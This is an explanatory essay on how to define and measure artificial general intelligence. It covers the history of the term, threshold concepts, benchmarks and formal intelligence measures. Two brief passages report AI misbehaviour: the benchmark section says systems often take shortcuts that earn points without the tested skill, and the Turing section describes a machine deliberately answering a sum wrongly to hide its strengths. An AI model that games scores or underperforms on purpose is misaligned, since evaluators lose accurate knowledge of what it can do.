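# General Intelligence in Machines: How to Define the Threshold, and Whether and When It Is Crossed

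## What general intelligence means and what a threshold would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, which means it can do, or learn to do, a wide range of mental work, whereas most software does one kind. People who use the term disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the machine must perform across it, so whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. Machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, as George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), but by others they still lack essential faculties.

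### Breadth and skill

Musser uses a pocket calculator and the first large language models to separate two properties that the word "intelligence" tends to merge. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, and performance level is how well it does them, usually in comparison with people. A calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but its range is narrow because it does only arithmetic. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. The first ones performed poorly, writing clumsily and getting a great deal wrong, but they were broad, since the same program would attempt a summary, a translation, a riddle or a recipe.

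AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is strong but narrow, like a calculator. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. A system can also be both weak and narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the example of SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 that moved simulated toy blocks in response to typed commands.

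*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a rough practical test for narrowness, which is to change the context or specification of a task slightly and see whether people have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works again. Somebody must turn a word problem about apples and prices into keystrokes before a calculator can solve it, whereas a language model can accept the same problem as written, though it may get it wrong. The paper also treats generality as a matter of degree. No machine with finite resources could be general without limit, and humans, though more general than the programs of 2023, are unlikely to be as general as an intelligence can be.

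Measuring breadth is harder than describing it. Researchers at Google DeepMind define generality, in words that *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". That definition has a performance level inside it. Take a list of tasks $T$, let $P(t)$ be the system's performance on task $t$, and let $\tau$ be the bar it has to reach. Its generality is then the share of tasks on which it clears the bar:

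$$G(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of tasks } t \text{ in } T \text{ with } P(t) \geq \tau}{\text{number of tasks in } T}$$

Raising the bar $\tau$ can lower $G$ but never raise it. Suppose a system matches an unskilled adult on 80 tasks out of 100 and an expert on 5. The same system is broad if the bar is an unskilled adult and narrow if the bar is an expert. Musser calls the level of intelligence a dimension independent of generality. That seems right for the concepts but less so for the measurements, because any reported breadth depends on the bar and the list of tasks someone chose.

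Two researchers whom Musser interviewed disagree about whether today's machines are general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first machines that had language. He argues that predicting the next word of any passage takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so there is no end to what one can ask of such a model. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness denies that today's machines are general, since they must consume the entire internet to learn and need vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Bach is objecting to the resources machines need rather than to the breadth or level of their skills, and a definition of AGI can take those resources into account or leave them out.

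### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, about the arms races that self-replicating factories and advanced AI might set off. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. What mattered to him was whether a machine could take over the job, and he did not require it to be conscious or modelled on the brain.

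The researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about approaches to powerful AI with broad capabilities and needed a title. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. At other times Goertzel has left open whether the suggestion came from Legg or from Peter Voss, another researcher in the same exchange. By Goertzel's account, the book appeared in 2005 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

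Goertzel had two objections to the rival term, "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", insulted people who had built very good specialised systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really do. "General intelligence" recalled the general factor that psychologists connect with IQ tests. Goertzel had doubts about "general" too, since every real system is better at some problems than at others. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated by what they saw as narrowness in their field.

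This group expected machines to reach human ability and then surpass it. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. A system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is called a superintelligence, but over the years the distinction between AGI and superintelligence has blurred. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, and that others are asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the United States Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms and defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak, partial and full AGI, but its full AGI must still perform roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond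 expert level, which no single person does.

Some of this ambiguity was there at the start. Gubrud wrote "rival or surpass" and treated the two together because merely reproducing human intelligence probably means exceeding it. A machine that reasons as well as a person also works without tiring and has direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners can copy it without putting each copy through a twenty-year education. He expected AI to develop unevenly and to bypass human equivalence. If he was right, a machine's strongest abilities will pass a person's long before its weakest ones match them, and few machines will ever be at "human level" in every ability.

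The meaning of "superintelligence" has also begun to shift. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered United States federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), the order gives the new term the same meaning the old one had in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. This would include a program that recommends films. Officials have until 28 November to propose a new definition. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Superinteligência ou só um novo nome para a IA?*, Cleber Zanchettin, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco, keeps to the older usage, in which AGI would be comparable to humans across many domains and superintelligence would vastly exceed them. He says current systems are not superintelligent.

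### Two senses of "threshold"

In many countries people gain the legal rights of adults on the day they turn eighteen, though they are otherwise much the same as the day before. Ageing is continuous, so legislators had to choose where to draw the line, and they could have chosen seventeen or twenty-one. Such a line can be sensible or foolish, and much can depend on it, but nobody could discover it by examining eighteen-year-olds.

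Water, by contrast, has a freezing threshold that nobody chose. It stays liquid as it cools from twenty degrees Celsius to one, but a few degrees lower its molecules lock into a hard crystal that takes up more room than the liquid did. People who had never heard of freezing would discover this change near zero if they kept lowering the temperature and watching.

"The AGI threshold" can mean a line of either sort. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) draws one like the age of majority, and does it in the open. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, learning, memory, tool use and social interaction. For a system $\pi$ it takes the worst result in each family $f$, written $F_f(\pi)$, and for each level $\ell$ it sets a gate $\theta_{f,\ell}$. A system reaches the level when it clears the gate in every family:

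$$F_f(\pi) \geq \theta_{f,\ell} \quad \text{for all } f$$

If one gate is lowered by a point, a system that failed before may pass without having changed. The paper's "AGI" level also requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement, expressed as a coefficient $\kappa$ greater than zero. This condition looks closer to a natural threshold such as freezing. Zero is a less arbitrary place for a line than, say, a score of 90 per cent, because a machine whose changes to itself make it better on balance may go on improving without help, while one whose changes do not will stall.

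Other writers claim outright that there has been a change in kind. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), notes that the landmark AI systems of earlier decades each had a particular purpose, and contends that the method and scale of training language models "did something new". Sloan adds that nobody will ever know exactly when generality arrived. The two claims are compatible, because a change can be real even if nobody can date it exactly. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) expected a messy series of small improvements that would blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. He also reported that many experts thought machines beyond that line could set off a recursive, accelerating process, in which case a gradual approach would still have abrupt consequences.

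A model can cross a chosen threshold for general intelligence without differing in kind from earlier models. Suppose a committee defines AGI as matching the median adult on at least 90 of 100 listed tasks, and three successive models manage 85, 88 and 91. The third model verifiably meets the definition, but nothing in the scores suggests that it differs from the second in any deeper way. There might also be a discontinuity in how models learn between the first and the second, even though both fall below the committee's threshold.

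An agreed definition and one sound measurement are enough to show that a machine has crossed a chosen line. To show a change in kind, researchers need measurements on both sides of the supposed jump and some reason to think the jump is in the machine rather than in the scoring. For example, a pass-or-fail exam can make a student's steady improvement look like a sudden success on the day the student reaches the pass mark.

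### How language models are made and tested

Most of the argument in 2026 is about systems built around large language models. To make one, engineers start from a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, initially random. They feed it a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next word or fragment of a word). The training program looks up which word really came next and calculates the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was:

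$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right word. The loss is about 0.69 if $p$ was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. A network will better predict the next word after "the capital of Peru is" if its parameters somehow encode that the capital is Lima, which is why training on words alone can give it knowledge about the world.

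This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and use tools such as a search engine. This training typically uses sample answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The parameters normally stay fixed after that, so what a user explains in one conversation becomes part of the model's input for that conversation but does not change the network.

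Scaling means training models with more parameters, data and computing power. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its training run was the company's largest up to then, according to OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark, quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. It was the first model OpenAI pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores can be misleading because the test questions may have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination, and because systems often find shortcuts that earn points without the skill the test was meant to measure.

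A model's test score also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it can do and what it remembers. In a long puzzle, one harness may drop the early moves once the text grows too long, while another keeps notes on them and lets the model run short programs to check its ideas. The same model can score very differently under the two. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one attempt to fix this, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of 2025, which runs systems under a common harness on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. The paper also notes that the leaderboard is limited because each benchmark still measures a specific capability, such as solving competitive programming problems.

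People disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from the network and how much from the harness. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the gains of the last couple of years came from the harness, with its loops, conditional rules and Python interpreters, and that the field was already moving away from scaling. The size of the Astra run suggests that OpenAI, at least, was not. Because a high score reflects the network and the harness together, someone who calls the result general intelligence should say whether they mean the network alone or the two combined.

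### What the evidence has to answer

Anyone who says that a machine has, or has not, reached AGI is answering three questions at once, usually without separating them.

Infobae sorts current definitions of human-level AI into AI that does well-specified tasks under supervision, AI that people can leave to work alone, and AI that surpasses everyone. People who say human-level AI is here generally mean the first kind, and people who say it isn't generally mean one of the other two, so they can both be right about the same machine.

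Whether any system meets the definition is, or should be, an empirical question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to write effective rules. Testers need a definition that specifies the tasks and the level of performance required, and their scores are meaningful only when reported with the model, the harness and the date.

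If the threshold is a line that someone has chosen, a system crosses it on a particular date, give or take the delay between building the system and testing it. If the threshold is a change in kind, the crossing may take years, which people can identify only afterwards. *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, from ACS, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun. He told reporters that people looking back will place the creation of AGI at "about this time". Forecasts of AGI need a definition as much as claims that it has arrived, because two forecasters who name different years may have different machines in mind.

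## Formal theories of machine intelligence

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. A smaller body of work tries to define intelligence mathematically for anything that can take in information and act, such as a person, a dog or a program, without using humans as the standard. Its best-known result is a formula by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg. According to Goertzel, Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence".

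### A score over all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it deals with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when things are going better. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. The agent then sees how the coins landed and earns a dollar if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this form once somebody decides what earns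 the reward.

Legg and Hutter write $\pi$ for the agent, $\mu$ for an environment and $E$ for the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and they cap it at 1. Since $E$ is infinite, its members cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. They measure simplicity by $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas the record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The agent's score, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its rewards:

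$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 10 bits long. Agent A earns 1 in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the 10-bit one. Agent B earns 0.5 in the 3-bit environment and 1 in the 10-bit one.

$$\Upsilon(A) = 2^{-3} \times 1 + 2^{-10} \times 0 = 0.125$$

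$$\Upsilon(B) = 2^{-3} \times 0.5 + 2^{-10} \times 1 \approx 0.063$$

B earned more reward in total, but A scores about twice as high because the 3-bit environment counts 128 times as much as the 10-bit one.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on their measure on average, even if it sometimes does badly in an odd environment.

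The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment and complex enough to carry little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. It uses the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in, revises them as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

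Some critics accept the general approach but reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The same effect decided the toy case. Two agents that differ only in how they handle very complicated situations will get nearly the same score, even though those may well be the situations people most want a general intelligence for.

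### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language with a built-in command for it may take fifty lines in another. To make $K$ definite, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On a different machine, the two environments of the toy case might swap lengths, with the first taking 10 bits and the second 3. The agents themselves would be unchanged, but agent A would now score about 0.001 and agent B about 0.125, so B would win by more than a hundred to one.

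For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can simulate any other given a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant. A system that uses these weights to predict a sequence will make at most a limited number of extra mistakes on a badly chosen machine, because it adjusts its predictions after each new item.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that agents have no such protection, because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. They constructed a machine on which very short programs describe a world where any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. If AIXI takes its initial beliefs from that machine, it will keep to the routine as long as it expects more than a minimal reward from doing so. It therefore never discovers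 that departing from the routine would not have ended its rewards.

Scores on the Legg-Hutter measure also depend on the choice of reference machine. An environment can be designed so that the first action of an AIXI built on an ordinary reference machine leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum. If the measure then uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

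Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and they are contrived. The 2007 paper acknowledged that changing the machine can reorder agents, but predicted that the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. It is surprisingly hard, however, to find a rule that excludes the bad machines, which can be close to ordinary ones. For example, a machine that keeps AIXI to a routine as long as the routine's expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum can run any ordinary program with about ten extra bits. A rule could require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. An earlier attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

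A ranking by $\Upsilon$ is therefore relative to the chosen machine. That may be tolerable when the agents are as far apart as a random button-pusher and a competent learner, since their order would probably be the same on any machine chosen without trying to rig the result. For two capable systems with different strengths, like A and B, the formula gives no neutral ranking.

### From a definition to a test

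Nobody can calculate the score, even after choosing the machine. To confirm that a program is the shortest for an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will finish, and it follows that no procedure can compute $K$. Researchers can find successively shorter programs for an environment, but in general they cannot tell whether a shorter one exists.

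Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them. The reply is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not help anyone determine whether a given machine has general intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

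One way round the problem is to count running time as well as program length when measuring complexity. A short program that takes a billion years to finish then no longer counts as simple, and the search for the best program becomes finite. José Hernández-Orallo used such a measure in the late 1990s for the C-test, a set of letter sequences graded by complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder, with complexity 12. It interleaves a, c, e, g with a, z, y, x, so the next letter is g. The test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker watches and predicts but never has to act.

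Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, went on to design tests in which the examinee acts. Their "anytime" test is meant for any human, animal or machine, however slow or fast, inept or brilliant. It uses a computable measure of complexity and saves time by choosing environments that suit the examinee's level. The tester can stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The environments must respond promptly and distinguish between good and bad agents. The last condition is needed because, as Legg and Hutter's own example shows, an environment can be enormously complex and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give complex environments more influence than the 2007 formula does, which partly answers the complaint about the 100-bit cut-off.

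Deciding how long to test an agent in each environment is a separate difficulty. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), which compared AI algorithms with humans, explains that if each environment lasts for a fixed clock time, a fast agent can begin by acting randomly, gather many observations and exploit them for the rest of the session. If the tester instead uses many environments with few interactions in each, many agents won't have the chance to find the pattern. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed drawing the environments at random from a class of games, with simpler games more likely to be chosen.

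The anytime test is a good answer to the objection that $K$ cannot be computed, but it doesn't solve the problem of which universal machine to choose. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that their tests measure general intelligence if unbiased universal machines generate the environments, and nobody has shown how to recognise an unbiased machine.

### Learning instead of skill

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can give a system skill at any number of tasks by programming in the solutions, which amounts to unlimited prior knowledge, or by training it on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new to it. Either way, the system may perform superbly and still be unable to cope with anything its developer did not prepare it for. Chollet calls skill merely the output of the process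 of intelligence, and he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula has roughly this structure:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks in scope of } \; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

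Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two programs become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game of the same difficulty, and both start with priors worth 10 arbitrary units. The first needs 90 units of experience and the second needs 990. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 100 and 1,000, so the first program is ten times as intelligent at this task.

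Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's give opposite results for a gigantic look-up table, a machine that stores the right response to every situation it could ever meet and does nothing but look them up. Legg and Hutter say that they do not care how a system works inside, so the table is intelligent on their view if it performs well in a wide range of environments. Under Chollet's definition, the table's contents are prior knowledge, which makes the denominator immense and the score close to zero. Large language models are nothing like a complete table, but a similar question arises. The text they learned from goes into the denominator whether it is counted as prior knowledge or as experience, so a model that passes an exam after reading much of the internet gets less credit than a student who passes after reading a textbook.

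Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on people when applied to AGI, because the score that matters comes from tasks that suit humans. His formula averages over a set of tasks, called a scope, and he thinks a measure of intelligence makes no sense without one. For general AI he recommends the human scope, with tests that assume only the sort of basic knowledge humans start with. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt at such a test. The mathematics would work equally well with a scope suited to octopuses.

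Chollet's definition can also seem too narrow. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. An old doctor who now learns slowly but makes excellent diagnoses is intelligent in an ordinary sense that Chollet's ratio misses. This ordinary sense may be the useful one for judging what a machine can do today, while Chollet's is better suited to predicting what it will do when the tasks change.

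### Limited resources and the artificial scientist

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. His reasoning program, NARS, is built on that assumption. It draws provisional conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more comes in. AIXI, by contrast, considers every possible environment and has unlimited computing power, so it avoids the problem that, on Wang's definition, intelligence exists to solve.

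Legg and Hutter quote Wang's definition and call such resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limited resources, mentioning them adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they had more resources than they needed. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

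The rat example is persuasive about brain size and computing power, but much less so about experience. People readily call a pupil who understands after one example brighter than one who needs fifty. Legg and Hutter's score also rewards fast learning within an environment, because a slow learner collects less reward along the way, so their disagreement with Wang is over energy, computing power and any training the agent had before the test. Joscha Bach's complaint about the resources today's machines need counts against their intelligence on Wang's definition, but only against their efficiency on Legg and Hutter's.

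Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, takes Wang's side and carries the objection further. He argues that Legg and Hutter, and Chollet after them, treat intelligence as a property of software, which is a mistake because software does nothing by itself. Let $f_1$ be the program, $f_2$ the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour was a success. The outcome is

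$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

and a change in $f_2$ or $f_3$ can turn success into failure while the program stays the same. He calls the habit of judging $f_1$ alone "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The objection about reference machines is, on this view, one symptom of the habit, because the reference machine is an interpreter that stands between the program and the world. The point holds for ordinary testing as well, where a model's score changes with its harness.

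Bennett's alternative treats program, body and surroundings as one system and compares systems by the tasks they can complete. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task B can and some that B cannot. Because this comparison uses no weights, the choice of machine cannot reverse a ranking, but many pairs of systems have no ranking. Agents A and B from the toy case may each complete something the other cannot, which would leave them unranked.

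He then defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to decide what is worth investigating, then plan and carry out useful experiments. It would need its own motives and a grasp of cause and effect, and it would have to balance gathering knowledge against using what it already has. A scientist is a sensible benchmark because nobody can supply the answers to research in advance. But this benchmark brings back the comparison with people that formal theories set out to avoid, and it is somewhat vague. If "at least as generally" means completing every task a human scientist could complete, a machine that failed at one unusual task would not qualify, even if it outdid scientists at all the others.

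As an alternative to Occam's razor, Bennett recommends choosing the hypothesis that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements, which he calls the weakest, rather than the shortest one. In experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing weak hypotheses improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing short ones. Binary arithmetic is a small domain, so the result is only limited evidence about general intelligence, but it suggests that a theory of general intelligence could reasonably be based on something other than short descriptions.

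### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

All of these definitions need to say which tasks count and how much. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into a general thesis: there is no such thing as AGI independent of a distribution of tasks, and a claim that leaves the distribution out is undefined rather than false. In his notation $\mu$ is no longer a single environment but a probability distribution over tasks $\tau$, which gives the chance of meeting each one. $B$ is a budget of resources such as computing time, memory and practice, and $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ is agent $A$'s performance on a task within that budget. The agent's generality is its expected performance:

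$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Suppose a system succeeds at 95 per cent of office tasks and 20 per cent of household repairs. Its overall success rate is 87.5 per cent if nine in ten tasks are office tasks, but 57.5 per cent if only half are. If the threshold for generality is 80 per cent, the system counts as general under the first distribution but not the second.

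Majumdar's case against "universal problem solving" is sound. If AGI must solve every problem, it must be able to determine whether any given program will ever finish, which no computer can do. If the problems are restricted to those a machine could solve, "universal" means only competence in a bounded domain, and the definition's meaning comes entirely from the restriction. The idea of a machine that can learn anything faces a similar difficulty. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

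In 2007 Legg and Hutter answered the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that they do not weight environments equally. The same point partly answers Majumdar's thesis. Their measure covers every computable environment but weights them by a stated distribution, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the thesis does not make it undefined. The thesis does undermine the claim that it is *the* measure of intelligence, but Leike and Hutter had already done so by showing how much the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet's definition is already explicitly relative to a scope of tasks. Majumdar's argument therefore rules out definitions that require success at everything or are supposed to need no choice of tasks, but it does not rule out definitions that name their tasks. As Majumdar notes, human competence also reflects the tasks that human life has presented, and a person is no more general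 in the absolute sense than a machine is.

He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's claim to AGI. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. If a change moves 1 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others, and performance on each task lies between 0 and 1, the average cannot move by more than 0.01. A system that averages 0.9 would still meet a threshold of 0.8, but one that averages exactly 0.8 could fall below it, as with any pass mark. The argument is stronger if a small change is one that alters every task slightly, as when a tester rewords all the questions. A system that depended on the original wording could then fail most of them, even though each new question is close to an old one.

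Majumdar also shows that no algorithm can correctly certify for every program whether it is an AGI, and that a system cannot reliably certify itself. These results limit what can be proved, but testers rarely have proof and can still estimate performance. Once they have fixed the distribution of tasks, they can draw 1,000 at random and estimate a system's success rate to within about three percentage points.

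*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) also defines generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, but notes that two systems can have the same average when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. It proposes plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely the successes spread, with a narrower spread counting as greater generality. Under its formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond gets a generality of about 0.11, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 20 gets about 0.04, though it can do all that the first can and more. The number measures how cleanly a system's success ends as tasks get harder, so it is informative only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can solve.

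### Whether the theories contain a threshold

Legg and Hutter's scale has a top and a bottom but no point marking where general intelligence begins. They could not say where humans fall on it. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether people might score no better than some learning algorithms. Chollet's ratio is also a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts his definition, infers that general intelligence is a scale rather than a property that a system has or lacks. Wang's definition separates systems that adapt under scarcity from those that do not, but that line is far too low to mark AGI, since a rat is well above it.

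Leike and Hutter describe a case in which the choice of weights alone produces a large gap in the scores. Their reference machine puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on one environment, where the first action determines whether the agent receives maximum reward for ever or none. Every possible agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Somebody who saw only the scores might think the agents were two fundamentally different kinds of mind, when they may differ only in their first move.

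Bennett and Majumdar both use chosen thresholds. Bennett's is the adaptability of a human scientist. Majumdar's definition requires the user to fix a level of performance and a tolerable failure rate in advance, and his mathematics works the same way for any numbers.

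## Definitions by comparison with people and their work

Most people define the level of performance that counts as AGI by comparison with humans. They then have to specify which humans the machine must match and at which tasks, and their answers differ enough to change whether the same machine qualifies.

### Conversation, jobs and ordinary thinking

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. He also saw that a machine might have to hide its strengths. In his sample conversation, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers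 105,621, which is a hundred too low.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. It rejects the imitation game as a test, noting that modern language models pass some versions of it and that people are easy to fool. In 1966 some users of ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their remarks into questions, felt that it understood them. The result also depends on the interrogator, since five minutes of small talk is far less demanding than an hour with someone who knows where such programs go wrong.

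In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, under which a machine has human-level intelligence when it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson hoped engineers would build educable systems that could learn any of these jobs, much as a new employee does, rather than a separate machine for each one. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the test alongside Turing's but acknowledges that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

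OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in that the machine has to outperform people rather than do an acceptable job, but looser in that "most" work is enough. The charter leaves open whether the humans are average workers or the best in each trade, and whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value.

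The economic value of work also changes as machines improve. If software does bookkeeping at almost no cost, bookkeeping becomes a smaller part of what people pay for, and the work that stays valuable is what machines still do badly. A machine could keep getting better at the jobs of 2018 and still not outperform humans at most of the work that is valuable at the time of the test.

The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a narrower economic test, in which a machine gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. The test usefully requires a long series of decisions in the real world, but it measures only profit.

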